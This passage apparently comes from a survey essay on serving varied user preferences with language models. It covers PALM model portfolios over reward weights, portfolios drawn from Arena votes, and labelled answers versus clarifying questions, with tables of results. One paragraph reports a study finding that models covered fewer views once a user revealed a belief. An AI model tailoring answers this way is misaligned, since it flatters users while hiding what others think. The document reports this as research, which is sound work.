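where Rᵢ is the model's average score on reward i, and f is an optional penalty for moving away from the original model. A portfolio is good enough if, for every possible set of weights, at least one of its models satisfies

J ≥ (1 − ε) · (best achievable J) − δ,

where ε and δ are small tolerances.

A few models can be enough because a model trained for one set of weights is often nearly as good for others. Suppose only three models are possible. A detailed one scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, a brief one scores the reverse, and a balanced one scores 0.8 for both.

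| Weight on helpfulness | Detailed | Balanced | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If a 20% loss is acceptable, the balanced model alone serves everyone. If the limit is 10%, the portfolio needs all three.

PALM first lays out a grid of weights, spaced so that every possible user is close to some grid point. It then trains models one at a time. Before each training run, it calculates an upper limit on how well any model could do at each grid point, and skips points where an existing model is already close enough to that limit. Finally, it removes unnecessary models by looking for the fewest that together cover every point (a set-cover problem), using a greedy algorithm that repeatedly keeps the model covering the most uncovered points. IA-Select would follow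 the same procedure if all intents were equally common and every page either always or never satisfied a user.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio never needs more than

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

models, where μ and α are settings that control the tolerances. The proportional loss ε is at most 2μ. The bound is very loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows 556 models for two rewards and about 230,000 for three. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller.

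| Task | Rewards | Points on the grid | Models optimised | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

(In the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" are settings that combine existing models as they write, so they need no new training.)

For portfolios of the same size, the worst-served weights usually lost less with PALM than with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM had an advantage in this comparison because it optimised more models than it kept, while the alternatives optimised only the ones they used. But an evenly spaced grid with a similar number of optimised models also generally did worse than PALM.

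Evenly spaced reward weights can produce nearly identical responses. For the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model with equal weights on two rewards gave nearly the same response as the model trained for only one of them. PALM instead chose weights of about 70% and 30%, and that model's response differed from those of both single-reward models.

PALM's guarantee covers every set of weights, however few users have it, whereas IA-Select would favour common ones. PALM also depends on which rewards the developer lists. No mixture of helpfulness and brevity, for example, corresponds to a view on gun control, and every model in the portfolio might still interpret "UPS" as the parcel company. The results come from automatic reward scores, so they don't show whether people could find the model that suits them.

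### Choosing a portfolio from existing models

A provider could also assemble a portfolio from existing models. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, studied about 89,000 votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare responses from two models. They found six models that covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. The top models presumably appeal to many of the same voters, just as the top pages for "UPS" may all serve people tracking parcels.

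They also report that five different rankings together account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for a single ranking. But each vote between two models has only two possible winners, so five unrelated rankings that each made a confident prediction would cover about 97% of votes by chance. Rankings based on one language separate the models much more clearly than rankings based on random groups of votes, which is better evidence of real disagreement. Language is also useful in practice because a system can identify it from the request.

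### One answer, several answers, a question or a guess

A system that knows a request could have several good answers must still decide what to show. For ambiguous requests, that choice depends partly on reading time. Suppose "UPS" has three meanings, intended by 70%, 20% and 10% of users. Each answer is 200 words long, each label 10, and a clarifying question 40. Suppose also that users read the answers from the most common meaning to the least and stop at the one they want.

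| What the user sees | Average words read | Users who must write again |
|---|---|---|
| The most common meaning only | 260 | 30% |
| Three answers without labels | 280 | none |
| Three labelled answers | 214 | none |
| A clarifying question, then one answer | 240 | all |
| A guess from the user's history, right 90% of the time | 220 | 10% |

Labels help because readers can skip answers to the wrong question. They would help less if readers could tell from an answer's first sentence that it addressed the wrong question.

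A single blended answer is more useful when users disagree about values, since people may want to see both sides. Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues that divide the public. Participants stated their position on an issue and rated one response to a question about it. The balanced responses had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On average, their approval was less than 10% lower than that of one-sided responses that agreed with the participant, and it differed by less than 5% between the two sides.

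That small loss makes guessing a user's side unattractive. If people rate an answer that agrees with them at 0.80, a balanced one at 0.72 and one that opposes them at 0.40, a system that guesses has to be right more than 80% of the time to get a higher average rating than the balanced answer.

Personalization may also please users while hiding from them what others think, a risk that approval ratings don't measure. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compares models' responses with the range of claims people make in online discussions, found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. The risk is much smaller for stable preferences about style. A user's history is a useful but unreliable guide to intent, because someone who searched for "UPS" yesterday to track a parcel may want a power supply today.

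### Labelled answers against clarifying questions

Saparina and Lapata compared IntentRL with ACT, a system trained to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. On Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about a passage, IntentRL's answers averaged 83.0 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, against 75.1 for ACT. The score doesn't measure how long people take to find the right answer in a list, whether they choose correctly, or how much they mind being asked a question. The two systems also used different underlying models, and another model simulated the user in ACT's conversations.

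A second comparison used the same model for both approaches. A larger model simulated every reply a user might give to the clarifying question, and the system answered each one. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which this produced every valid answer.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, labelled answers | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Untrained model, clarifying question | 36.6% | 8.4% |
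| IntentRL, labelled answers | 61.0% | 74.1% |
| IntentRL, clarifying question | 55.3% | 63.4% |

IntentRL was trained to list answers but not to ask questions, so its better results with lists are not surprising. Without that training, asking a question did better on Ambrosia. Some of the failures also came from the simulated users, who left out plausible replies. Real users know which answer they want, but they may not know enough about the passage to explain it, and a reply of "no" may still leave several possible meanings.

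The comparison left out clear questions, for which a clarifying question adds an unnecessary turn and a list adds unnecessary reading. Saparina and Lapata suggest a hybrid that offers the interpretations as multiple-choice options and lets users type their own if none fits. This seems sensible for "UPS". It would work less well for gun control, because asking people which side they are on and answering accordingly would only tell them what they already think.

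### The case against showing several answers

The most practical objection is reading effort. Search metrics were designed for people who scan titles and short extracts, whereas five 300-word responses take over six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Studies of how many long responses people read by choice are hard to find. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had participants rate eight responses to each of three questions, but paid them $13 an hour. NoveltyBench sets patience at 0.8, which implies that 41% of users reach a fifth response. If the true figure for long responses is 0.5, only 6% do. Short, labelled answers reduce the problem, and Stray and colleagues needed only two short paragraphs to get similar approval from both sides. A developer who plans to show five full responses should first measure how many users read all five.

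Another objection is false balance, in which giving two views equal space suggests that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this can happen if the range of reasonable answers is badly defined. Their own definition counts an answer as reasonable if a significant share of people would agree with it, so a popular but false belief would qualify unless another rule excluded it. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models do this poorly. Stray and colleagues avoid much of the problem by testing only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

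Weak options can also make a good answer less useful. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, fewer than half of IntentRL's answers were right, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may pick a wrong one. If one answer is right for 90% of users and a second is right for the other 10%, showing both helps only if fewer than 10% of users choose the wrong one. Labels make mistakes less likely when the answers differ in meaning, since users know whether they meant the planet or the element. They help much less when the answers are competing solutions to the same problem, so the system should check those solutions where it can and show the best one first.
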